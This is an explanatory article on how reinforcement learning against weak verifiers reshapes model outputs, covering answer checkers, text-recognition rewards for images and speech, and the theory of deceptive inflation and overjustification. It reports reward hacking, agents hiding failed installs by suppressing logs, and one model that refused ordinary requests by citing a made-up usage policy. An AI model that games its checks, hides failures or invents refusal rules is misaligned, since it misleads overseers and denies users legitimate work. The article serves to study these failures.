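# How training against a weak verifier reshapes a model's outputs

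## What a verifier rewards and what it can miss

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs. Developers usually apply it late, once the model can already write text or draw images, to improve a particular skill, such as solving equations or putting the right words on a picture of a shop sign. The model being trained is called the policy, and whatever scores or accepts its outputs during training is called the verifier. The verifier is usually a program, because people are too slow and too expensive to grade as many outputs as training needs. These programs often miss things a careful person would notice. Over a long training run, the outputs therefore shift toward forms the program can read or happens to score well, and sometimes toward faults it cannot detect.

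### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt, such as a sum, and produces several answers. The verifier scores each answer, often as 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the average for that prompt become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. If one answer in four passes, the policy moves toward everything in that answer, including its wording and layout. If all four pass or all four fail, the scores are the same and the policy learns nothing from them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this loop on arithmetic problems for up to 500 rounds, with 64 problems a round and four attempts at each, for a total of up to 128,000 scored answers.

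An answer affects the policy only through its score, and the developer's intention plays no part in the training loop. Two answers with the same score therefore count the same, no matter how different they would look to a reader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers as a lossy compression of what people want, in which a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score.

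### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a rule-based program that takes the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box at the end of the text, and compares it with an answer key, or runs code against a set of tests. The company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes adding two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for the required format.

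A learned reward model can score answers to tasks that have no answer key. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those choices and can then give any new answer a number. A language-model judge instead grades each answer by following written instructions. For generated images, text-recognition programs read the lettering and compare it with the requested words, which can favour oversized letters. People can also be the verifier, directly or indirectly. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of an online course on this kind of training that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that had learned partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model would validate nearly anything a user said, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

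Developers choose among these by task. For its earlier model V3, DeepSeek used rules wherever a rule could settle the question, because it judged that rules resist manipulation, and a learned reward model for everything else, including creative writing (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It used no learned reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained exploited the reward model's errors.

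A weak verifier misses differences that a careful person would notice and care about. Identifying one requires a better judgement to compare it with, called a reference judgement, which can come from careful people, known answers or a stronger checker. Egashira and colleagues worked with sums, where the right answer is always available, so throughout training they could record both the score from their flawed verifier and the score a perfect one would have given. Elsewhere, researchers often use a larger model as the reference, but it can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a small judge and found that a far larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, also gave the outputs very high marks. When they read the outputs, they saw that the model was refusing ordinary requests, citing a usage policy it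 had made up, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate.

### Two errors that pull in different directions

A verifier that only accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | Correct: training makes it more likely | False negative: training makes it less likely, although it is good |
| Bad output | False positive: training makes it more likely, although it is bad | Correct: training makes it less likely |

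Answer-matching rules usually err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). A checker that compares text character by character can reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that on mathematics problems, the answers such checkers accept are right at least 99% of the time, but the checkers accept on average only 86 to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of the right answers.

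False negatives in training narrow a model's outputs, because an answer earns reward only if it is correct and in a form the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first almost nothing passed. Then one of their two models, from the Qwen family, began to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic improved from there. The other, OLMo, filled its answers with repeated English words, which led the language-detection program to misclassify them. Both models learned the arithmetic, but later than they would have with a sound verifier. This kind of learning requires an accepted form that the model can find, so if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, training on that subject teaches nothing.

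Language models that act as verifiers tend more toward false positives. In a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. However, Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model with the opposite pattern, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

False positives let a model earn reward for wrong answers. In another of their experiments, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer that was close enough to the true one. By about round 50, the policy had settled on answers that were close enough, so the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Because almost all outputs now passed, the scores no longer differed, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with an error-free verifier. Some other kinds of false positives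 drove accuracy almost to zero.

### Quirks and random noise

You can't predict which of these things will happen from the error rate alone, because it also matters whether the errors follow a pattern. With random noise, the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good or bad, as if the verifier occasionally flipped a coin. A quirk is a systematic error tied to some other feature of the output, such as its language, its format or a particular word.

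The effect of noise follows from a short calculation. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a bad output, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a good one. A good output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a bad one earns ρ⁺, so the good output's lead is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, J is 0.6. Good outputs still score higher on average, but by a smaller margin, so training moves in the same direction more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing useful from the scores, and below zero training favors bad outputs. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the scores on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean scores. A Llama model collapsed at 30% noise, where the formula predicts only slower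 training, so tolerance for noise also depends on the model.

When a verifier has a quirk, such as wrongly favouring outputs with a certain feature, training makes that feature more common, so the verifier's error rate changes as training proceeds. Random errors don't have this effect because the policy can't influence them by changing its outputs. A low error rate before training can therefore be misleading. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near misses and halved its range of tolerated answers, keeping only those on one side of the correct value. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start but trained a worse model, apparently because its score pushed consistently in one direction, toward either overestimates or underestimates.

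### Reshaping and reward hacking

Answering in Chinese and giving near misses are both adaptations to a quirk of the verifier, but a reference judgement distinguishes them. Training against the verifier changed the form of the Chinese answers, which were still correct. The near misses are reward hacking, because the verifier's score rose without the improvement it should measure. Wang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for cases where the true objective gets worse.

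Reshaping can be harmful. A correct answer in Chinese is of little use to someone who asked in English and cannot read Chinese. The output is no worse when judged against an answer key, but much worse when judged by that reader. OLMo's padded answers are even harder to classify, since the padding did not help with the sum and served only to trigger a language detector. How to classify such cases depends on which reference judgement one picks, and it is better to name that judgement than to argue over the label.

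### Optimization pressure and the drift penalty

The harder a process selects for score, the more the verifier's quirks show up in the outputs. The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. There are far more chances to hit one of the verifier's errors when n is 60,000 than when it is 4. Reinforcement learning builds up the same kind of pressure over many rounds.

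Researchers commonly measure the result as drift from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives to an output y, and π₀(y) the probability it had in the starting model, then

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y from the trained policy

An unchanged model has a drift of zero. For best-of-n, the standard estimate of drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000.

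Developers often penalize this drift by training the model to maximize the score minus β × KL, where they choose β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kinds the reward model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a penalty for making answers likely that were unlikely under the starting model. An answer that has become 100 times more probable receives a penalty of β × log 100, or about 4.6β.

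The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The factor depends only on the score, so if a good answer and a bad one both pass, their probabilities grow by the same factor and the ratio between them stays what it was in the starting model. The penalty can therefore limit how much more likely a false positive becomes, but it limits deserved passes in the same way.

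### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization curves

The general worry is older than machine learning. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, which Lambert traces to Hoskin in 1996, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert separates this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy scores better even on new prompts, but the higher score no longer means that it does better at the intended goal.

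*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how proxy and true scores diverge as a policy is optimized against the proxy. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) stood in for human judges. The researchers used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the policy's drift from its starting point, the gold score followed d(a − bd) under best-of-n, which peaks at d = a/(2b), and d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

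Gao and colleagues attribute most of that fall in the gold score to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise would not produce the fall, at least in the simple cases they analysed. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting on it would favour some outputs only because their noise was high, but the gold score would keep rising.

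The curves have held up in later work. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and in their theory the safe amount of drift grows with the logarithm itself. Ten times the data therefore allows about 2.3 more units of drift, regardless of the starting amount. They tested this by selecting and reweighting outputs of the starting model, so it remains untested on policies changed by reinforcement learning.

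The drift penalty helped less in these experiments than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, with or without a penalty. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with language-model judges that grade without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the fall, but adding a drift penalty did not prevent it. Lambert still calls the penalty the main control used in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave it out.

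## Image checkers: why lettering grows and distorted letters survive

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, often misspell the words that should appear in those pictures. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning, using a text-recognition program as the verifier. The program rejects some lettering that people can easily read, so training makes the lettering larger and straighter. It also accepts some visibly malformed letters, so training does little to remove them.

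### From picture to score

The program first reads the picture and outputs a string of characters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). A formula then compares that string with the requested words. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, give the usual form as

S = 1 − Nₑ / Nₜ

where Nₜ is the length of the requested text and Nₑ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If the prompt specifies "speed" and the program reads "sped", one insertion repairs the word and the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the program finds no text at all, five letters are missing and the score is 0.

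This formula depends on the picture only through the string that the program reads, so the size of the letters, their typeface and the rest of the scene matter only if they change that string. Flow-GRPO, a common method for training image models, runs the usual training loop on a group of pictures for each prompt (24 in the first study below). Suppose that half of the group shows a car on a city street with small lettering on its door, some of which the program misreads. The other half shows little except a car door with enormous lettering. The second half scores higher on average, and leaving out the street doesn't lower its score.

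### Lettering that people can read and the program cannot

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, found this effect in the image model FLUX.1, using about 20,000 training prompts and 1,024 test prompts. In one example, a model trained with GDRO, the paper's own method, produced lettering that is correct to a human reader but so slanted that the program gives it 0.50 out of 1, a false negative. A model trained with Flow-GRPO drew the words larger and upright and scored 1.0, but the words dominated the picture and much of its detail disappeared. For another prompt, the Flow-GRPO model turned a map with words on it into a giant banner, with nothing of the map left.

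On the test prompts, Flow-GRPO raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 training steps and to 0.95 after 400. To find out how much of this gain people could see, the researchers showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures. Each set had one picture from the untrained model, one from GDRO and one from each of the two stages of Flow-GRPO. The participants picked a winner for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality, or called a tie among the three trained models.

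| Model (recognizer's score) | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1 (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among the trained models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were ties, so people mostly saw no difference in spelling between models that scored 0.87 and 0.95. The last 0.08 apparently came from lettering that was easier for the program to read. The tie option did not include the untrained model, so the 83% does not mean that all four models spelled equally well. The untrained model won only 2% of the votes, and the early part of the training probably improved the spelling.

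When people chose among four pictures for quality, they picked the untrained model's four times as often as the most optimized model's. Vote splitting between the two Flow-GRPO models, which have much in common, does not explain this result, because together they won only 26% of the quality votes, against 67% for the other two models.

GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO model both scored 0.87 with the recognizer, but GDRO won about twice as many votes on both prompt match and quality. A model can therefore reach that score without giant lettering. GDRO learns from 16 pictures per prompt that the untrained model made in advance, which may keep it closer to ordinary layouts. But with its drift penalty halved, GDRO reached 0.85 within 100 steps and produced pictures with visible stripes.

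A second human study found a similar effect. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained another image model, Stable Diffusion 3, and asked 12 expert raters to compare the results. Flow-GRPO raised recognized text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. A second model, which was also rewarded for resembling a set of reference pictures, reached the same accuracy, and the raters preferred its looks to Flow-GRPO's in 85.3% of comparisons. The reference pictures came from a different generator, Qwen-Image, so they may have improved the second model's looks as well as preventing damage. The margin may therefore overstate the harm caused by training against the recognizer.

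Mao and colleagues also added a drift penalty, the standard remedy, to Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy fell to 0.80, and the pictures still looked worse than those of the model with reference pictures. Mao and colleagues say the penalty is hard to set because a strong one blocks learning and a weak one doesn't prevent reward hacking.

Training against a recognizer can also make lettering smaller. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to draw single letters in the style of a film poster. The reward was the probability that a recognizer assigned to the right letter, and the generator began to draw several small copies of it. When testing their models, the researchers shrank the pictures to 25 by 25 pixels because recognizers could not interpret larger characters, which may also be why small copies scored well in training. They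 fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by e^−(n−1), where n is the number of letters the recognizer finds, so two copies keep 37% of the reward and three keep 14%.

Researchers also use recognizer scores to compare training methods. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists text accuracy of 0.92 for Flow-GRPO and 0.95 for a newer method, AWM, alongside two other automatic scores. A gap that small is weak evidence that people would see a difference in spelling, since participants in the GDRO study mostly saw none between 0.87 and 0.95.

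### Correcting the score

Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected score that falls when the rest of the picture gets worse:

corrected score = r × (u − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the recognizer's score. UnifiedReward, a learned model, rates each image from 1 to 5 on match to the prompt, coherence and style, and u is the average of the three ratings. Subtracting 3 makes small changes in u count for more, because u mostly lies between 3 and 4. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw.

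The untrained model scores 0.449. Training with Flow-GRPO raises the score to 0.548 at step 160, but it falls to 0.481 at step 400, while the recognizer's score climbs throughout. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models. GDRO scores 0.570 at the same recognizer score as the step 160 Flow-GRPO model.

The researchers say that UnifiedReward tracks the trend of reward hacking but cannot measure its extent precisely. The human votes support this. People strongly preferred the untrained model on prompt match and quality, but the corrected score still ranks the most optimized model above it because the large gain in r outweighs the fall in u.

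The formula also needed a change for a second task, GenEval, where the verifier checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Flow-GRPO raised this score from 0.62 to 0.89, but its pictures turned into almost flat drawings with plain backgrounds. UnifiedReward's mark for prompt match also went up. The prompts were phrases such as "a photo of two trains", and a flat drawing of two trains satisfies most of that. The researchers therefore left this mark out of the corrected score for GenEval. That is reasonable, but they had to know which pictures were bad before they could choose which mark to drop.

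### Malformed letters that pass

Developers train text-recognition programs to recover words from incomplete evidence, such as worn print and partly hidden signs. This makes the programs worse at judging how well letters are drawn. Zhu and colleagues describe two resulting errors. The program may use learned language patterns to repair a damaged word, reading an "E" with a missing stroke as a normal "E". It may also skip text that is too blurred or distorted to read with confidence.

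When the program reads distorted lettering as the requested text, the score rises because the string matches the request even though the picture does not. Skipping garbled text can help only if the text was not requested, because the extra characters would otherwise add to the edit distance. A requested word that the program skips still counts as missing.

The researchers tested whether recognizers and general AI models could flag malformed characters in generated images. An answer counted as correct if the number of flagged characters was between 70% and 143% of the true number. The researchers scored the systems by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the malformed text and raises few false alarms. They also trained two detectors on 1.4 million samples, a mix of hand-marked images and synthetic Chinese characters in which a program had deleted, swapped or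 added strokes.

On whole English images, all three recognition programs scored 0.000, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 0.170, and the two detectors scored 0.86 and 0.87. The recognition programs are built to output text and have hardly any way to report a bad letter, so their zeros are less meaningful than they seem. GPT-5's score is more informative because it received the same instructions as the detectors. However, the detectors had an advantage because they were trained on similar images. One of them scored 0.75 on pictures from a Gemini model that had supplied none of their training images.

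The researchers then used a detector as the verifier. Half of the reward measured whether the words matched the request. The other half measured letter quality, which was 1 minus five times the share of malformed characters. Letter quality was therefore 0.5 when a tenth of the characters were malformed, and 0 when a fifth or more were. The table shows the average share of malformed characters, calculated from their results on one set of test prompts.

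| Reward used in training | FLUX.1, English | Qwen-Image, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary recognizer | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Detector | 1.2% | 2.7% |

For English, training with the ordinary recognizer had already removed most of the malformed letters. The program can't recognize a badly deformed letter, so the reward falls and training removes such letters. Those that remain are mainly letters with errors a careful reader would notice but that are still recognizable. For Chinese, training with the ordinary recognizer removed less than a third of the malformed characters, while training with the detector removed well over half. One likely reason is that many Chinese characters are still recognizable with a stroke missing. But the two columns come from different image models, and Qwen-Image had far fewer malformed characters to begin with.

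The same detector gave the reward and did much of the scoring, including every figure in this table, so the table would not show whether the image model had learned to exploit the detector's errors. Three existing benchmarks with their own text scores provide some separate evidence. For FLUX.1, switching from the recognizer's reward to the detector's raised the score from 0.754 to 0.845 on one benchmark and from 0.736 to 0.811 on another, and left the third unchanged. These benchmarks use ordinary recognizers, so they support the claim that spelling improved but cannot confirm that the letters are better formed.

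The two kinds of measurement sometimes disagree. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the detector instead of the recognizer, one benchmark's word accuracy rose by 8 points while the detector's score for matching the requested words fell by 8. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark scores flawed text too highly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the detector's scores for letter quality, which were almost the same for both models (0.943 and 0.944).

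The detector also has false negatives. On the pictures from the Gemini model, its F1 score fell from 0.75 for normal lettering to 0.57 for extremely stylized fonts, where it has trouble distinguishing decoration from damage. A model trained against it for long enough might therefore drift toward plain typefaces. The researchers also found that training only on text rewards inevitably harms a picture's overall appearance, so they added rewards for appearance in later experiments.

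### Artifacts outside the lettering

Verifiers that judge the whole picture have similar blind spots. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under four different rewards:

- HPS, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present
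- ORM, a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPS and GDino combined

Training on one reward mostly raised that reward's score and closely related ones, and often lowered the others. Training on HPS produced glaring colours and less accurate scenes. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple pictures with the object in the middle. Combining HPS and GDino reduced these biases without removing them. Under all four rewards, the pictures contained artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

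To test whether reward models could detect such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with artifacts. A reward model got one point for rating the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would score about 50%. Eight existing reward models scored between 39% and 68%.

These models failed in different ways. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, so it would usually push training neither toward artifacts nor away from them. MANIQA, a model that rates image quality, scored the flawed picture higher in 122 pairs, so training on it could make artifacts more common. UnifiedReward, the model behind the corrected score in the GDRO study, got 65%, with 92 ties.

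Hong and colleagues describe the artifacts as a loophole that the policy exploits. Their evidence that the artifacts persisted is stronger than their evidence that training caused them. They built a detector, ArtifactReward, by tuning a vision-language model's instructions on about 200 example images, and it scored 80% on the test pairs. During training on the other rewards, the ArtifactReward score did not meaningfully improve. A separate judge, GPT-4o, rated the smaller Janus-Pro model's images as more realistic after training on any of the four rewards. It rated the larger model's images as less realistic after training on HPS or GDino alone, and more realistic after training on the other two.

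Adding ArtifactReward to training helped in every case. With HPS, the smaller model's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours were less saturated.

A reward model can agree with people fairly well on ordinary pictures and still have this kind of blind spot. HPS correctly predicted people's choices between pictures 73% of the time in a test by Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), but its accuracy on the artifact pairs of Hong and colleagues was only 53%, close to guessing. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues use accuracy at predicting these choices to classify image reward models as weak or strong, and argue that weak ones are easier to exploit. Accuracy in their test ranged from 60% for CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits a text, to 88% for the best preference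 model. When they trained an image model on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7% over 400 steps while two preference scores fell by 3% and 4%.

### The same reward in speech

Developers also train text-to-speech systems with an edit-distance reward. The system speaks a sentence, a speech recognizer transcribes it, and the reward depends on how many characters in the transcript are wrong. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this error rate is insensitive to fluency and to prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

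Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, measured the effect on a Korean voice model for call centres. They trained it on the error rate and a term for how probable the audio was. Character errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system in the study, but the pitch flattened until the speech was almost monotone. Twenty-seven listeners then judged which of two recordings sounded more natural, and the researchers converted their 596 votes into Elo ratings. The model's rating fell from 1150 to 754. Under the usual Elo formula, listeners would prefer the earlier voice about nine times in ten. Each rating is rough because the votes covered nine systems, but the gap is very large.

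Adding a reward for sounding like the original speaker made matters worse. The error rate rose to 42.6%, and many recordings failed to end. Training the original model on human judgements instead worked better. After two rounds of 200 comparisons each, its rating was 1190 and its error rate was 3.60%.

In speech, the counterpart to enlarged lettering is slower talking. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) reports that systems trained on recognition accuracy tend to speak more slowly, which makes their speech easier to recognize. The paper adds a reward for varied pitch and a penalty for recordings whose length differs from the median of their group. That penalty compares recordings only with others from the same model, so it would not apply to a slowdown they all shared.

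Another option is to change what the verifier detects. In ordinary Japanese spelling, the same characters can have several pronunciations, so a transcript can be correct even when the system mispronounced the words. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) uses a recognizer that writes in kana, a script that represents sounds, and calculates the error from the kana transcript.

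### When the user wants a readable sign

Large, plain lettering is sometimes what the user wants. One prompt in the GDRO study describes a highway billboard "prominently displaying" the words "gas next exit 2 miles". Large, upright letters are easier for both drivers and the recognizer to read. For a label that a machine will scan, slanted lettering with a score of 0.50 is worse, regardless of what people think of it.

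Another prompt describes a vintage suitcase on a rustic wooden table, with sunlight from a nearby window and a sticker that reads "world traveler adventures". If the words filled the frame, most of the requested picture would be missing. Whether large lettering is a fault therefore depends on the prompt, and a verifier that compares only strings of characters has no access to the rest of the prompt.

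The votes on prompt match are the best evidence on this question for the GDRO prompts, because voters could weigh the words against everything else. The most optimized model won 9.5% of these votes and the untrained one 26.7%, even though the untrained model spelled worse. This suggests that, on average, people thought the lost scenery mattered more than the better spelling. The large lettering may still have won on individual prompts, such as the billboard.

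A more direct test would check whether the size of the lettering follows the prompt. A model that draws large letters on billboards and small ones on stickers has learned to write legibly. If it draws large letters everywhere, it has adapted to its verifier's quirk, and it gives up scenery to make correct spelling visible to a program that reads only the words, which is a form of overjustification. Users who want bigger letters can ask for them, but they can't easily restore the scenery with a better prompt, since the suitcase prompt already specified the table, the window and the light.

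## Paying a cost to be seen: overjustification and deceptive inflation

Oversized lettering raises a picture's score but makes the rest of the picture worse. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of such tradeoffs for human evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the verifier is a reward model trained on people's choices. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues worked out what training produces when the evaluators see only part of it.

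The problem appeared in some of the first experiments with this method. OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

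### True and apparent returns

Let s stand for everything that happens in one attempt at a task, such as every command an agent runs and its result. The return G(s) is the attempt's true value to the evaluator, who sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Different events can produce the same log, so the evaluator holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that s′ is what happened, given the log. The apparent return is the average true value over those possibilities:

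G_obs(s) = the sum of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′) over every possible s′

The evaluator can err in either direction:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For a whole policy, J is the average true return over its attempts and J_obs the average apparent return.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the best possible one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if its true return is lower than the best policy's and the evaluator underestimates it less.

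In an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both behaviours with a child who has to clean the house but wants to play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents look up from the television and see cleaning in progress, is overjustification, because the detour slows the work and annoys the parents. Neither definition requires intent, so a policy that arrives at the behaviour by trial and error also meets it. Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people accept a loss to prove their good qualities. Emmons replied that in this case the evaluator bears the loss.

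### A worked example

Suppose an agent can finish a task silently or write a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the task fails, the agent can admit it or hide it. A silent success and a hidden failure both leave an empty log.

| Outcome | True return | Apparent return | Evaluator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, empty log | 10 | 5 | Underestimates by 5 |
| Success, long log | 8 | 8 | None |
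| Failure, admitted | 0 | 0 | None |
| Failure, hidden | −1 | 5 | Overestimates by 6 |

The 5 comes from the evaluator's belief that an empty log has a 6/11 chance of being a success, which gives the log an expected value of 10 × 6/11 − 1 × 5/11 = 5.

When the task succeeds, training favours the long log because it looks to the evaluator as if it is worth 8 points rather than 5. This is overjustification, because the evaluator stops underestimating the result but loses 2 points of true value. When the task fails, training favours deceptive inflation, in which the agent hides the failure. Hiding it looks 5 points better to the evaluator than admitting it, but is actually 1 point worse.

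If the task succeeds half the time, the best policy is worth 5 on average but appears to be worth 2.5. The trained policy, which logs its successes and hides its failures, is worth 3.5 but appears to be worth 6.5.

After this training an empty log always means a hidden failure, but the evaluator still values it at 5. An evaluator who knew the policy would value it at −1, so admitting failure would look better. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is at work and reasons perfectly, a case they call unrealistic.

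### The theorem

The theorem compares a policy that is best for appearances with one that is best for true value. If neither is best on both counts, the policy that is best for appearances must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

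average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy that maximises J_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that maximises J, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the evaluation error must shift in the worse policy's favour by at least the amount its true return falls short.

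Most of the assumptions are there to show that training maximizes J_obs. The same events must always produce the same observation, although different events may share one. The probability that a person chooses one attempt over another must be a logistic function of the difference in apparent return. People's belief must not depend on the policy. The training data must contain unlimited comparisons, and the learning algorithm must treat people's choices as if those people had seen everything. The rest of the proof is arithmetic and doesn't need a fully trained policy. If one policy looks better than another but is worth less, it shows at least one of the two failures relative to the other policy.

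The theorem covers only changes in error relative to the best policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the trained policy is better than it looks but still far from the best. They also leave out what happens after the feedback. *RLHS* (2025) objects that a person may later act on a false impression, and that the theory doesn't count the resulting harm.

### The software-installation examples

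The paper's examples involve an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In one, the agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming Nvidia's chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts another r points. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt, and assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure.

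Take r = 1 and an even chance of success. Installing CUDA with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and installing it with errors suppressed is worth 3. But at p_H = 0.5, suppressing errors looks to the person as if it is worth 4.5, so training selects it. Training selects suppression whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here, so the person would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure for training to select normal logging.

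A person's suspicion can also make the outcome worse. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, for 1 point. But stopping leaves a silent log, and with p_H at 0.9, that log looks to the person like −4.4 points. Training therefore selects an open attempt to install CUDA, which looks like −2.5 points and is worth the same. The person ends up 3.5 points worse off than if the agent had stopped.

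In the other example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log stays silent if this succeeds. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1, and using a verbose log reduces the value of success to 4. If success and failure are equally likely, installing quietly is best, averaging 2 points. A person who thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success gets an agent that uses verbose logs and averages 1.5 points. A person who puts that chance at 90% gets an agent that never tries to install NumPy, because the silent log makes doing nothing look worth 4.5 points when it is worth 0.

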